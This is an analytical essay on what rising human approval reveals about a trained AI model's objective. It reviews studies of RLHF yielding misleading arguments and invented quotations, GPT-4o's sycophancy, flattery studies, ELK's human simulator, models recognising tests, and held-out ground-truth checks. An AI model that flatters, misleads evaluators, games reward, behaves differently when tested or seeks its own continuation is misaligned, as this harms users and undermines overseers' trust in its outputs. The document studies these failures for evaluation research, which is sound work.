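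A model trained this way usually can't work out the right answer, and the reward model can't identify one, but it can still favour arguments that sound good. In the reruns, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Even the starting model that Wen's team had released answered B 88.5% of the time, which the team had not known. With two options per question, answering this way is close to guessing. Accuracy in the original experiment was about 52% before training and 50% afterwards.

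Chandna and colleagues then fixed the set-up with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 because Llama 2 could not take in texts that long. They also had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training.

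This is good evidence that the original failure was not inevitable. When the model could find the right answer and the reward model could check it, accuracy rose with the score. But Chandna and colleagues ran no human study, so nobody knows how often people would have approved the repaired model's answers. Approval would probably have risen, since more answers were correct. The remaining wrong answers, more than a quarter of the total, could also have become more convincing.

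The repair changed several things at once, so Chandna and colleagues ran another version in which stories were again missing or shortened, but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, and there was still no reward hacking, which they defined as a rising training score with falling accuracy. The missing and shortened stories alone therefore can't explain the original pattern. The newer model or the new instructions must have mattered too, but Chandna and colleagues did not have the computing budget to test them separately, since one run took about three days on eight high-end processors.

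Besides correcting mistakes, the new instructions described a system that marks each quotation as verified if it matches the story word for word and unverified otherwise, and told the reward model not to trust unverified ones. Invented quotations were one of the main ways the original model had misled people. If the marking discouraged invented quotations, the repaired experiment shows the benefit of adding a check against the source as well as of fixing bugs.

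Wen and colleagues' central finding was that approval rose while correctness stayed roughly flat. A run in which the training score rises and accuracy stays near 50% could produce the same finding with human evaluators, but it would not count as reward hacking under Chandna and colleagues' definition. Their version with shortened stories therefore doesn't rule out misleading arguments.

The critique is weaker on programming. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense code, which would help explain why the trained model's programs were hard to read. But they did not rerun this experiment, and they say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

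### The reply, and what survives

In a reply that Chandna and colleagues published alongside their critique, Wen's team said they had deliberately included the flaws in the reward models to create a small artificial case of flawed supervision. They said they had not instructed the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or rewarded deception as such. They argued that using a score a model can exploit does not mean intending the model to exploit it, since many ordinary training scores are exploitable.

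The team defends its setup as realistic, arguing that popular training software often shortens texts and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may still have to do so. It withheld the story from the reward model to represent people who do not have time to check long documents. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentioned this choice. They add that the earlier experiments it was modelled on gave judges other help, such as a debate between two models or a tool that verified quotations.

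Both sides have a point about realism. A hospital's reviewers might well approve a summary of a long patient record without reading the whole record, and an evaluator with three minutes can't read a 5,000-token passage carefully. But those evaluators could at least look something up in the passage. The reward model had no access to it, so it had less information than the people it was supposed to imitate. A competent developer who wanted correct answers also would not normally train a model on questions it mostly could not answer.

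The faults raised in the critique were in the training, not the evaluation, so the evaluators' verdicts still stand. People approved the trained models' outputs more often, although the outputs were little or no more correct, and made more mistakes when judging them. A single such case refutes the claim that rising approval guarantees rising correctness.

These results cannot be used to estimate how often standard RLHF has this effect, or how strongly. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they think the reported effects are probably inflated. That seems right for the reading task, but the size of the effect on the programming task is uncertain because nobody in the dispute tested a repaired version.

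Bugs contributed to the result, but that should give little comfort to a developer deciding whether to trust approval. Companies' training code has bugs too, and approval rose despite them. Without the answer key, Wen's team would have seen that people increasingly believed the model, but not that it was guessing.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that showed a related failure in a product with, by the company's count, 500 million weekly users. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI published a longer account within days.

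According to the longer account, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were only one of several changes. OpenAI had also adjusted how the model used its memory of past conversations and trained it on fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the causes.

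The small trial before release measured approval through thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and product usage. Though the users' ratings were precise, none of these measures could distinguish an answer that helped users from one that merely pleased them. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The expert testers had not identified sycophancy either. Some were more worried about a change in the model's tone and style, a concern that was vague but close to the actual problem.

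Users also helped to expose the problem. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, over the weekend, and had decided by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, before it began the full withdrawal. Feedback from a much larger group over several days differed from the feedback in the small trial. This may be because more people met the behaviour in situations where it mattered, or because written complaints carry information that a thumbs-up does not.

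The episode is evidence about real use, so it avoids the complaint that researchers had set up an unrealistic experiment. It is not a second measurement of the effect that Wen and colleagues reported, because OpenAI released no approval figures or before-and-after accuracy, and it judged the update a failure mainly because the model broke the company's own rules about behaviour. Chandna and colleagues accept that production systems have learned to mislead people, but they attribute this to training on users' feedback rather than on paid annotators' ratings. The distinction is reasonable, because a contractor who rates advice about someone else's business plan has less reason to enjoy praise of the plan than the person who wrote it.

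### Why people rate flattering answers highly

In personal advice, the rater has a stake in the answer. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 language models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members judge who was at fault in a dispute. The forum had decided that the writer of each post was in the wrong, but on average the models told the writer they were not in the wrong in 51% of cases.

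In the next experiment, 804 participants read about a dispute of this kind and imagined themselves as the person at fault. Some read an AI answer that endorsed the person's behaviour, and others read one that agreed with the forum. Another 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that Cheng and colleagues had set either to affirm the user or not to. In both experiments, people rated the affirming answers about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the affirming chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

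Meanwhile, their judgement worsened. People who received affirming answers were about 62% more convinced that they had been right in the imagined disputes, and 25% more convinced in the live conversations. They were also 28% and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The version that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026 reports three experiments with 2,405 participants and puts the models' excess affirmation at 49%.

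A forum's verdict is a collective opinion that may reflect the habits of American Reddit users, and the participants' own conflicts had no forum verdict at all. The experiments therefore show approval diverging from outside opinion, and from what is probably good for the people involved, but not from established fact. They also compare two styles of answer and do not measure the effect of training.

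Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, combined user ratings with questions that have correct answers. They used instructions to create four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. They told an "objective" version to put accuracy before agreement, a second to flatter the user mildly and a third to flatter the user strongly. The fourth, a baseline, had no special instructions. All four scored between 53% and 54% on a general knowledge test with no user pressure. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed for a wrong answer, the objective version finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, compared with 59.6% for the baseline, 44.7% for the mildly flattering version and 8.7% for the strongly flattering one.

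In a separate study, 200 people each talked with one of the versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. They rated the objective version lowest for respect, at 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the strong flatterer. They also rated it lowest for satisfaction, at 3.76 compared with 4.41 for the baseline, and trusted it less than the baseline.

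Ratings for the baseline and the strong flatterer did not differ significantly on any of these measures, although one was correct almost seven times as often as the other under pressure. The most accurate version therefore received lower ratings, and the ratings did not show which version was least accurate.

However, people did not see this difference in accuracy. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but approval in conversations about policy, where there was no right answer to check. They note that their results do not show anyone knowingly preferring a wrong answer. The objective version may also have sounded colder. Its instructions told it to be respectful, but the experiment did not separate the effect of disagreement from that of tone. When 198 other people used the four versions for feedback on two practice emails, the final emails did not differ detectably in quality.

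The results also depend on what people mean by approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 participants had short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The flattering AI received 54.6% of the choices, compared with a third if all had been equally popular. Those who chose it tended to say that it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging AI more often called its advice objective. Some users, then, can distinguish an AI they enjoy talking to from one that gives good advice, but a single thumbs-up combines the two judgments.

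People also like flattery only up to a point. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants read responses to personal and work conflicts that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. Their ratings improved as the responses went from critical to neutral or affirming, then fell as the flattery became stronger. They generally did not find the most flattering responses any warmer, except in conflicts about personal relationships. Human raters will therefore catch crude flattery, but training on their approval favors the level they like, where the remaining bias is harder for them to notice.

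### How a mild preference becomes a strong tendency

These studies show what people approve of, but a preference for agreement can change a model only by affecting its training. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed this effect mathematically. They took the answers the original model already gives and compared the average reward of those that endorse the user's belief with the average reward of the rest. If the endorsing answers score higher, optimisation at first makes them more common. Whether this gap exists depends on the biases in the human preferences used to train the reward model.

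Suppose, for example, that a user wrongly believes that antibiotics cure colds. The original model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user otherwise, and agreeing answers score half a point higher. Under the standard formula for reward models, that gap means raters prefer an agreeing answer in 62% of comparisons, which is only a mild bias. If training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(score/λ), as in the earlier three-answer example, then:

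share that agree = 0.2·e^(0.5/λ) / (0.2·e^(0.5/λ) + 0.8)

The model agrees with the user 29% of the time at λ = 1, 65% at λ = 0.25, and about 97% at λ = 0.1. The trained model can give false answers almost every time even if nobody prefers them strongly or consistently. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, and derive the smallest correction that stops sycophancy from increasing.

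*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model's answers before and after RLHF. After RLHF, more than 80% of the answers received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. Four kinds of misleading language also increased: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression). The increases were substantial in a marketplace test. In a political neutrality test, they ranged from about 4% for paltering and unverified claims to nearly 10% for weasel words. These measures overlap with correctness but differ from it, because an answer that palters may contain no false statement.

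Training on approval can also reinforce an unwanted trait while making answers better. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a model so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", its better answers tended to mention "AI" and its worse ones did not. They then applied ordinary preference training, with GPT-4.1 ranking the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. Yet the share of answers that mentioned "AI" rose from 19% to 100%, and the model's win rate against its earlier version also rose.

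Human raters made similar choices. They chose an answer with the word over one without it in 36% of the pairs they compared, and did the reverse in only 1.3%. Hahm and colleagues produced the same kind of amplification with brand promotion, political propaganda and talk of self-preservation, this time by selecting the highest-scoring of several answers.

This experiment did not measure correctness, and the preferred answers were better by design, so it is not another case of approval rising while correctness stays flat. The result also depends on a link between quality and bias that the researchers built in, and without that link the bias did not grow. But a preference shows which answer someone chose, not why. If a medical model's best answers also happened to recommend one company's products, reviewers could correctly judge that the answers had improved and still train the model to advertise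 by approving them.

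## From observed behaviour to the objective pursued

Even if all 20 of the medical model's extra approvals went to correct answers, the company would not know what the model pursues. The model may pursue correctness and get more approvals because more of its answers are right. It may pursue approval, and aim for correctness only where reviewers would catch a mistake. It may pursue something else and gain approval in the process. Or it may have learned a set of habits, such as quoting guidelines and ending on a reassuring note, with no single objective behind them.

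A model's objective could differ from the intended one and still be close to what the company wanted. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, notes that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means to it. For example, a reviewer may approve medical answers that cite research because she expects them to be more accurate. A model that learns from her verdicts could end up pursuing citations, whether or not they are relevant. The objective could also be remote from medicine. A model that pursued its own continued use would have a reason to answer well for as long as bad answers might get it replaced.

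### What the rise does to the odds

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a piece of evidence on two competing explanations. Multiply the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities that each gave to the evidence:

odds after = odds before × P(rise, if it pursues correctness) / P(rise, if it pursues approval)

Suppose approval had a 0.90 probability of rising if the model pursues correctness and 0.95 if it pursues approval. The first figure is a little lower because correct advice can be blunt or unwelcome. The ratio is about 0.95, so if the company started with even odds, the rise would change them to about 49 to 51 for correctness against approval. The rise is therefore very weak evidence that the model pursues approval rather than correctness.

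More rises in approval would not help show that the model pursues correctness. If each were independent evidence, ten in a row would move the odds of correctness from even to about 37 to 63. Ten rises among the same reviewers are not independent, so the real movement would be smaller. Someone who began at nine to one in favour of correctness would still be at about 8.5 to one after the first rise. That confidence may be reasonable, but it does not come from the rise in approval.

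### A question on which the aims part

The company could instead ask about something its reviewers get wrong. The standard first-aid advice for a nosebleed is to lean forward, so that blood does not run down the throat, but many people believe you should tilt your head back. Suppose the reviewers believe this too and would approve the wrong answer. Suppose also that a model pursuing correctness gives the right answer 90% of the time, failing only when it doesn't know the answer, while a model pursuing approval gives it 30% of the time, perhaps because it sometimes mispredicts what reviewers think.

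A correct answer triples the odds that the system pursues correctness, so even odds become 75 to 25. A wrong answer, which has a probability of 10% if the system pursues correctness and 70% if it doesn't, divides those odds by seven. Either result shifts the odds more than ten rises in approval do.

When all four explanations are considered, the correct answer is less decisive than the pairwise odds suggest. The figures below are invented, including the equal starting shares. Those for "something else" and for habits are especially rough, because each of these explanations covers many possible systems.

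| Explanation | Before any evidence | Chance that approval rises | After the rise | Chance of a correct nosebleed answer | After a correct answer | After a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues correctness | 25% | 90% | 25% | 90% | 43% | 5% |
| Pursues approval | 25% | 95% | 26% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Pursues something else | 25% | 90% | 25% | 50% | 24% | 26% |
| Has habits, no single objective | 25% | 85% | 24% | 40% | 18% | 30% |

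A correct answer makes the pursuit of correctness the leading explanation, but at 43% it is still less likely than not.

The obvious next step is to ask more questions of this kind. Three correct answers would multiply the odds that the model pursues correctness rather than approval by 27 if, given what the model pursues, its answer to one question carried no information about its answers to the others. This condition can easily fail. A model might pursue approval but mistakenly expect its reviewers to judge answers as doctors would, and so get every such question right. If this mistake were the whole source of the 30%, three correct answers would multiply the odds by only about 2.4. Using questions on unrelated topics, where reviewers go wrong for different reasons, reduces the problem. The table's calculation relies on the same independence between the rise in approval and the nosebleed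 answer, so the question should not come from the batch whose approval rose.

The 30% also depends on the model treating the nosebleed question like any other. If the wording marks it as an exam question with an answer key, a model that pursues approval is more likely to answer correctly, and the ratio falls towards one.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalises this worry. A test covers a finite set of interactions, and a system's behaviour may depend on a signal that correlates with being tested. Two hypotheses about a system are equivalent under a test if they assign the same probability to every possible set of results. The likelihood ratio is then one, so no analysis of the results can separate them. Under stated assumptions about how flexibly systems can behave and what evaluators can observe, Santos-Grueiro concludes that passing the test identifies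 only a class of systems that comply in test conditions, which includes both systems that comply everywhere and systems that do not.

A model may do better on exam-like questions without any strategy, simply because it saw many of them in training. The result shows that rival explanations exist, but not how probable they are. It is a reason to make test questions resemble ordinary use, and Santos-Grueiro agrees that tests remain useful for finding failures. Testing also has practical problems, because someone has to know the right answer to each question and keep it out of training.

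### The human simulator and the direct translator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines a case in which reviewers cannot supply the right answers. In this hypothetical case, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after various sequences of actions, and carries out a sequence whose predicted footage people like. With some sequences, a robber would take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the footage still showed one.

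To predict that footage accurately, the system must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state. The developers therefore train an extra component, the "reporter", to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to be confident of the answer.

Two different reporters would score perfectly in that training. The *direct translator* translates the system's own representation of the vault into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and the list of actions, and gives that answer. Their answers match whenever people can tell what happened. If a theft involves tampering too subtle for people to notice, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

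In the medical case, a direct translator asked about a dose would report what the model's knowledge of pharmacology implies, and a human simulator would report what the reviewer would believe. Their approval rates would be the same on every question that reviewers can judge correctly, and the human simulator's would be higher on the rest. A human simulator could be a fixed procedure for producing answers, with no aim at all, and still win approval as reliably as if it were pursuing it.

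Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered several ways to separate the two, and one of them resembles the nosebleed question. A person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then supplies the true answers. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer happens to check for numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong, so training will correct the reporter.

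However, training could correct the reporter in the wrong direction, by teaching it to simulate a much more careful observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. That reporter would also get the answer right, but it would still miss an attack that relied on physics no human understands. Test questions that fool ordinary raters therefore rule out a simulator of ordinary raters, but not a simulator of very good ones. A model that reports what the best doctors would believe might be a fine product for a hospital, but it isn't enough when the model has relevant information that doctors lack.

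Christiano, Cotra and Xu look for training methods that work in the worst case, so they reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails. They show that training could produce a human simulator, but they do not claim that it usually would. They say it is not obvious which reporter training would find.

### What behaviour leaves undetermined

Two mathematical papers are about how far anyone can infer goals from behaviour. The motivating case in both is a machine that learns what people want by watching them, but the reasoning also applies when people try to infer what a machine pursues.

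Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into two parts. A reward function R assigns values to actions in each situation, and a "planner" p turns that reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour:

behaviour = p(R)

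For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward function. For example, a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour. An observer therefore cannot rule out any reward function from behaviour alone, without assuming something about the planner.

Suppose the medical model tells a user to tilt their head back. It may be pursuing approval and be good at getting it, pursuing correctness but be bad at first aid, or even pursuing disapproval but always doing the opposite of what would achieve it. More observation does not help distinguish these possibilities, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

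All these explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so a hospital that knew the model's complete behaviour would not need to choose between them unless the system changed. If the developer makes the model more capable, a model that is skilled at seeking approval will become more persuasive, while one that has the right goal but gives poor first aid will give better first aid.

People infer one another's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, which they call normative assumptions. It would similarly help to assume that if the medical model passes exams in emergency medicine, it is probably not just bad at handling nosebleeds. This assumption about the model's competence is sensible, but the company would have to defend it, and people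 have much less experience of how competence and goals combine in language models than in each other.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask what remains uncertain when the observer does know how the agent turns rewards into behaviour and has unlimited data. Several reward functions usually still fit the data. Some differ only trivially, as when one doubles every reward in another. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits leads to the same result in the intended use, and they find that this is usually true for computing the best behaviour in the environment where the data came from.

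Inferring an AI system's objective from its observed behaviour can fail badly in a new environment. One medical chatbot might have the objective of getting useful information from patients, and another the objective of ending conversations. At the first clinic, a follow-up question gets a useful reply half the time, and the patient gives up and leaves the other half. Each chatbot assigns a value of 1 to the outcome that meets its objective and 0 to the other, so asking the question has an expected value of 0.5 for both. If they are otherwise alike, they behave identically, and no amount of data from this clinic will distinguish them. At a second clinic, where 90% of patients give up, the expected value of asking is 0.1 for the first chatbot and 0.9 for the second.

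Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any values chosen for the actions whose effects differ between the old and new environments, some reward function fits all the data from the old environment and assigns exactly those values in the new one. The theorem applies to a broad class of inference methods, but it requires rewards that can vary with what happens after an action. If rewards depend only on the situation and the action, this particular ambiguity disappears.

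Data from both clinics would distinguish the chatbots. Skalse and colleagues likewise suggest that data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity. The company may learn more about the model's objective from 100 questions asked by a new type of patient, or with a different consequence for a wrong answer, than from another 1,000 of the old kind.

### Whether simplicity or honest data can break the tie

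Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit the same data. "Give correct answers" sounds simpler than "give the answers that these reviewers, with their particular misconceptions, would approve". Perhaps we should therefore consider the simpler objective much more likely from the start.

Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea by measuring simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward function together. This measure does not rule out even the perverse agent, because reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. Some of the shortest descriptions are absurd, such as one of an agent whose only goal is to do exactly what it does. The result depends on using a reasonable programming language, and the claim that sensible descriptions are much longer rests on informal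 argument. Still, the result shows that simplicity alone is a poor guide to the objective.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu are more hopeful about the choice between their two reporters, the human simulator and the direct translator. The simulator has to model how a person reasons about everything in the scene, while the translator needs only something like a dictionary between the system's concepts and ours, which could be much shorter. However, the model of human reasoning has a fixed size, and the dictionary grows as the system's concepts become less like human ones. If the system represents a room as a collection of atoms, a rule for counting the people in it could be very long.

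Favouring reporters that compute less looks somewhat better. The direct translator can reuse conclusions the system has already reached, whereas the human simulator has to work out a person's beliefs from scratch. Christiano, Cotra and Xu could not rule out that some well-chosen training set would make honest reporting take less computation than simulating a person.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a later proposal to favour reporters whose answers are harder to predict or respond more to changes in the system's internal state. A human simulator could also meet this standard by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose between stories a person would find equally believable.

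None of this gives the company a number to put into Bayes' rule. That number would depend on how simple each objective is for the network to represent, which the company can't judge from the length of the objective's description in English.

Another reason for optimism is that the training data may favour honesty. In many domains, people approve correct answers more often than incorrect ones, and a language model learns from a lot of text whose writers were trying to tell the truth. Christiano, Cotra and Xu find it plausible, at first sight, that the most natural way for a system to answer would be to translate the information it already contains.

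Shared errors among the raters work against this. Suppose reviewers label 100 answers and get five wrong because of the same misconception. A reporter that is always right matches 95 of the labels, and one that simulates the reviewers matches all 100, so training favours the simulator. If the five errors were random slips, neither reporter could predict them and the simulator would have no advantage. The case for honest data is therefore strongest where raters rarely share mistakes, or where developers reward correctness separately, as OpenAI says it does for ChatGPT. It is weakest on questions the raters find hard, which is also where the company most needs to know.

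The evaluator can look for some signs of simulation without knowing the answers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe two nearly identical break-ins, one with obvious tampering and one where tampering would be hard to see. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the obvious case is suspect. A medical version would present the same dangerous dose in plain language and in technical notation, and check whether the model warns about both. Inconsistent answers could also come from a failure to understand the notation. Consistent answers are weak evidence of honesty, since a capable enough reporter could make its answers consistent to look honest.

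### Whether there is an objective to find

The most basic objection is that training on approval may give a system no objective at all, or one that does not resemble the training score. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) imagines someone who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as those for recognising rubbish and picking it up. Turner sees no reason to expect these to include computations about the button itself, and predicts that the robot will not mainly pursue reward.

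A system pursues reward in Turner's sense only if it reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. Turner argues that training need not produce such systems just because it selects for high reward, since it selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies reward. If a robot gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, training selects for reaching the goal as strongly as for getting the reward.

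This argument weakens the inference from "trained on approval" to "pursues approval", but it doesn't support the inference to "pursues correctness". Correctness is only one of the things that correlated with approval in training. A confident tone, a familiar structure and agreement with the reader often correlated with approval too, and training may have strengthened any of them.

Turner's thesis also leaves more room for approval-seeking than its title suggests, because it concerns the numerical training signal. A person's approval is an event in the world, like rubbish going into a bin, and a system could pursue it while being indifferent to the signal. Before anyone rates its answers, a language model has also been trained on text about people who flatter, persuade and try to please, so it already has patterns of that kind that further training can strengthen. Turner acknowledged not having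 analysed how this earlier training affects the thesis.

The argument covers one family of reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO, which Wen's team used. Even for that family, it is a prediction based on how the updates work, not a proof. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer whose objection prompted the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, maintains that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

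Some evidence suggests that current models do not have a single fixed objective. Naveed and Fain compared versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions, and the versions' accuracy under pressure varied widely. The objective that model pursues, if it has one, depends heavily on its prompt.

If habits explain the model's behaviour, evidence about one kind of question carries over poorly to others. A model with a stable objective of being correct would pursue it on both nosebleeds and drug interactions, so testing the first would give some evidence about the second. With habits, the company might find that the model answers first-aid questions excellently and still learn very little about how it answers questions on drug doses. A company that is sceptical about objectives therefore has to do more testing.

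### What a misleading answer shows

An answer that misleads people does not by itself show that the model aimed to mislead them. Wen and colleagues called the effect they reported "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended". They mean that the *developers* did not intend it, and the term does not cover what the model intended.

The results of their programming experiment can be explained without claiming that the model aimed to deceive. The model had no access to the verdicts of the students who later judged its programs. Any habit that helped a broken program pass the two tests used in training would have raised the model's score, and could also have helped the program pass the students' own tests. The results are compatible with an aim to deceive, but also with a model that had no representation of the students.

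Showing that a model aims to mislead would require evidence of behaviour that makes sense only as an attempt to mislead. For example, a model might fit its false claims to each reader's gaps in knowledge, in situations unlike those in training, and stop when misleading the reader no longer serves any purpose. Researchers would still have to rule out that the model was just adjusting its answers to the reader, as it does for many harmless reasons.

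Wrong answers can refute the claim that a model *always* pursues correctness if the model gives the right answer under other conditions. Suppose the medical model repeatedly advises leaning forward when it is told that an emergency doctor will read the answer, but tilting the head back when it is told that the usual reviewers will. Ignorance is then no longer a good explanation for the wrong advice, because the model can produce the right advice. Without that comparison, one wrong answer would not refute the claim, since a system that pursues correctness can make mistakes.

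But the company still would not know what the model does pursue. A model that pursues approval would tailor its advice this way, and so would one that pursues its own continued use and treats reviewers as the people who decide on it. A model with no objective might have learned that the word "doctor" tends to precede textbook language and that signs of an ordinary reader tend to precede folk remedies. The model might even pursue correctness on most topics and lapse only where its training rewarded a popular mistake.

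The company could try to tell these explanations apart by changing the reader in ways that the training never covered. If the instructions describe a reviewer with unusual beliefs, a model that pursues approval should adapt to them, while one that relies on old associations probably will not. A model that follows instructions closely might also adapt, so adapting would not prove that the model pursues approval. The first result, that the advice changes with the reader, may still be enough to decide whether to release the model. A hospital that has seen this change knows that it cannot rely on the model to stay correct, whichever explanation is true.

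## Checks against answers kept out of training

Instead of asking reviewers whether the medical model improved, the company could compare the model's answers with right answers that it obtained elsewhere. The comparison is a held-out ground-truth check if it meets four conditions:

- Someone established the right answers without relying on the raters.
- Nobody used those answers to train the model or to choose between versions of it.
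- The questions come from the tasks that the claim covers.
- The model cannot tell the questions apart from ordinary use.

A check that misses one of these can still be useful, but its score means something different.

### What each condition protects against

If the company's usual reviewers wrote the answer key, they would wrongly say that someone with a nosebleed should tilt their head back. The check would then measure agreement with the reviewers, which the company had already measured.

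An AI grader can bring this problem back less obviously. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a test of how well several Claude models follow Anthropic's written principles. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, graded about 1,000 conversations for each model. Anthropic warns that a model may score well just because it reasons like its grader. It also tested whether Claude models grade more generously when they believe that another Claude wrote the text. Opus 4.8 did not, and Opus 4.7 did so by at most 0.4 points out of ten. These results suggest little favouritism, but a grader can share a mistake with the model it grades even if it doesn't know who wrote the answer.

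The ban on choosing between models is easy to break by accident. Suppose a company trains 20 versions, each of which would get exactly half of all such questions right, and tests every version on the same 250 questions. Chance typically moves each score by about three points. If the versions' lucky guesses are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 56% on average, but it would score only about 50% on a fresh set of questions. A company that releases this version and reports 56% overstates its accuracy by six points, even though no answer entered the training data. Rewriting one model's instructions until its score rises has a similar effect.

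The questions also have to resemble the intended use. Exam questions state the patient's age, weight and medicines clearly, but real patients may leave out an important drug. The way questions are chosen can also distort a comparison. To test whether its models invent results from tools they do not have, Anthropic kept prompts on which Claude Opus 4.6 had done so. This makes Opus 4.6 look worse than other models, as Anthropic notes in the system card. Similarly, a medical company that retested only the questions its old model got wrong would see an improvement from almost any new model, even one that was no better overall.

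The last condition can fail if a small clue reveals the test to the model. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, imagine an AI agent that builds a test for deceptive scheming and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can read the name. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, and a reviewer might not think to look for it.

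A check also needs a rule for scoring questions that the model declines to answer. On four sets of factual questions, Opus 4.8 gave fewer wrong answers than the five other Claude models that Anthropic tested, mainly because it more often said that it was unsure. When Anthropic subtracted wrong answers from right ones, Opus 4.8 scored about the same as Opus 4.7. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the successor to Opus 4.8 is more accurate overall but makes slightly more false factual claims. A hospital might reasonably prefer Opus 4.8's caution, since telling a patient to ask a pharmacist does less harm than guessing a dose.

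### How much a score can show

Even a perfect answer key leaves the luck of which questions the company happened to ask. If two models have about the same accuracy p, and each answers its own n questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their scores is

margin = 1.96 × √(2·p·(1 − p) / n)

With 250 questions per model and accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two models is about nine percentage points, so a rise from 50% to 56% could easily be chance.

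The company can do better by giving both models the same questions. Questions that both get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the difference, so what matters is d, the share of questions that exactly one model gets right. When the difference is small, the margin becomes roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(d / n)

If d is 20%, the margin on 250 questions falls to about 5.5 points, so the same rise to 56% is slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

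Published checks are often much smaller than this. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on expert-level hacking tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of them (±12.9 points) in at least one of five attempts, and GPT-5.4 solved 71.4% (±19.8 points). These figures are consistent with 19 and 15 solved tasks out of 21. The institute judged GPT-5.5 its strongest model overall on such tasks but said its lead was within the margin of error. Chance could explain the lead even in the most favourable case, in which GPT-5.5 solved every task GPT-5.4 did plus four more. If the models were equally good, four differences would all favour the same model one time in eight.

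When a failure could injure someone, the company will care more about how often the model fails than about which version is better. Suppose the model answers 300 randomly chosen questions with no failures. If its failure rate were 1%, the probability of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. At that rate, a service that answers 10,000 patients could still fail 100 of them. With no failures in n questions, the bound is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions.

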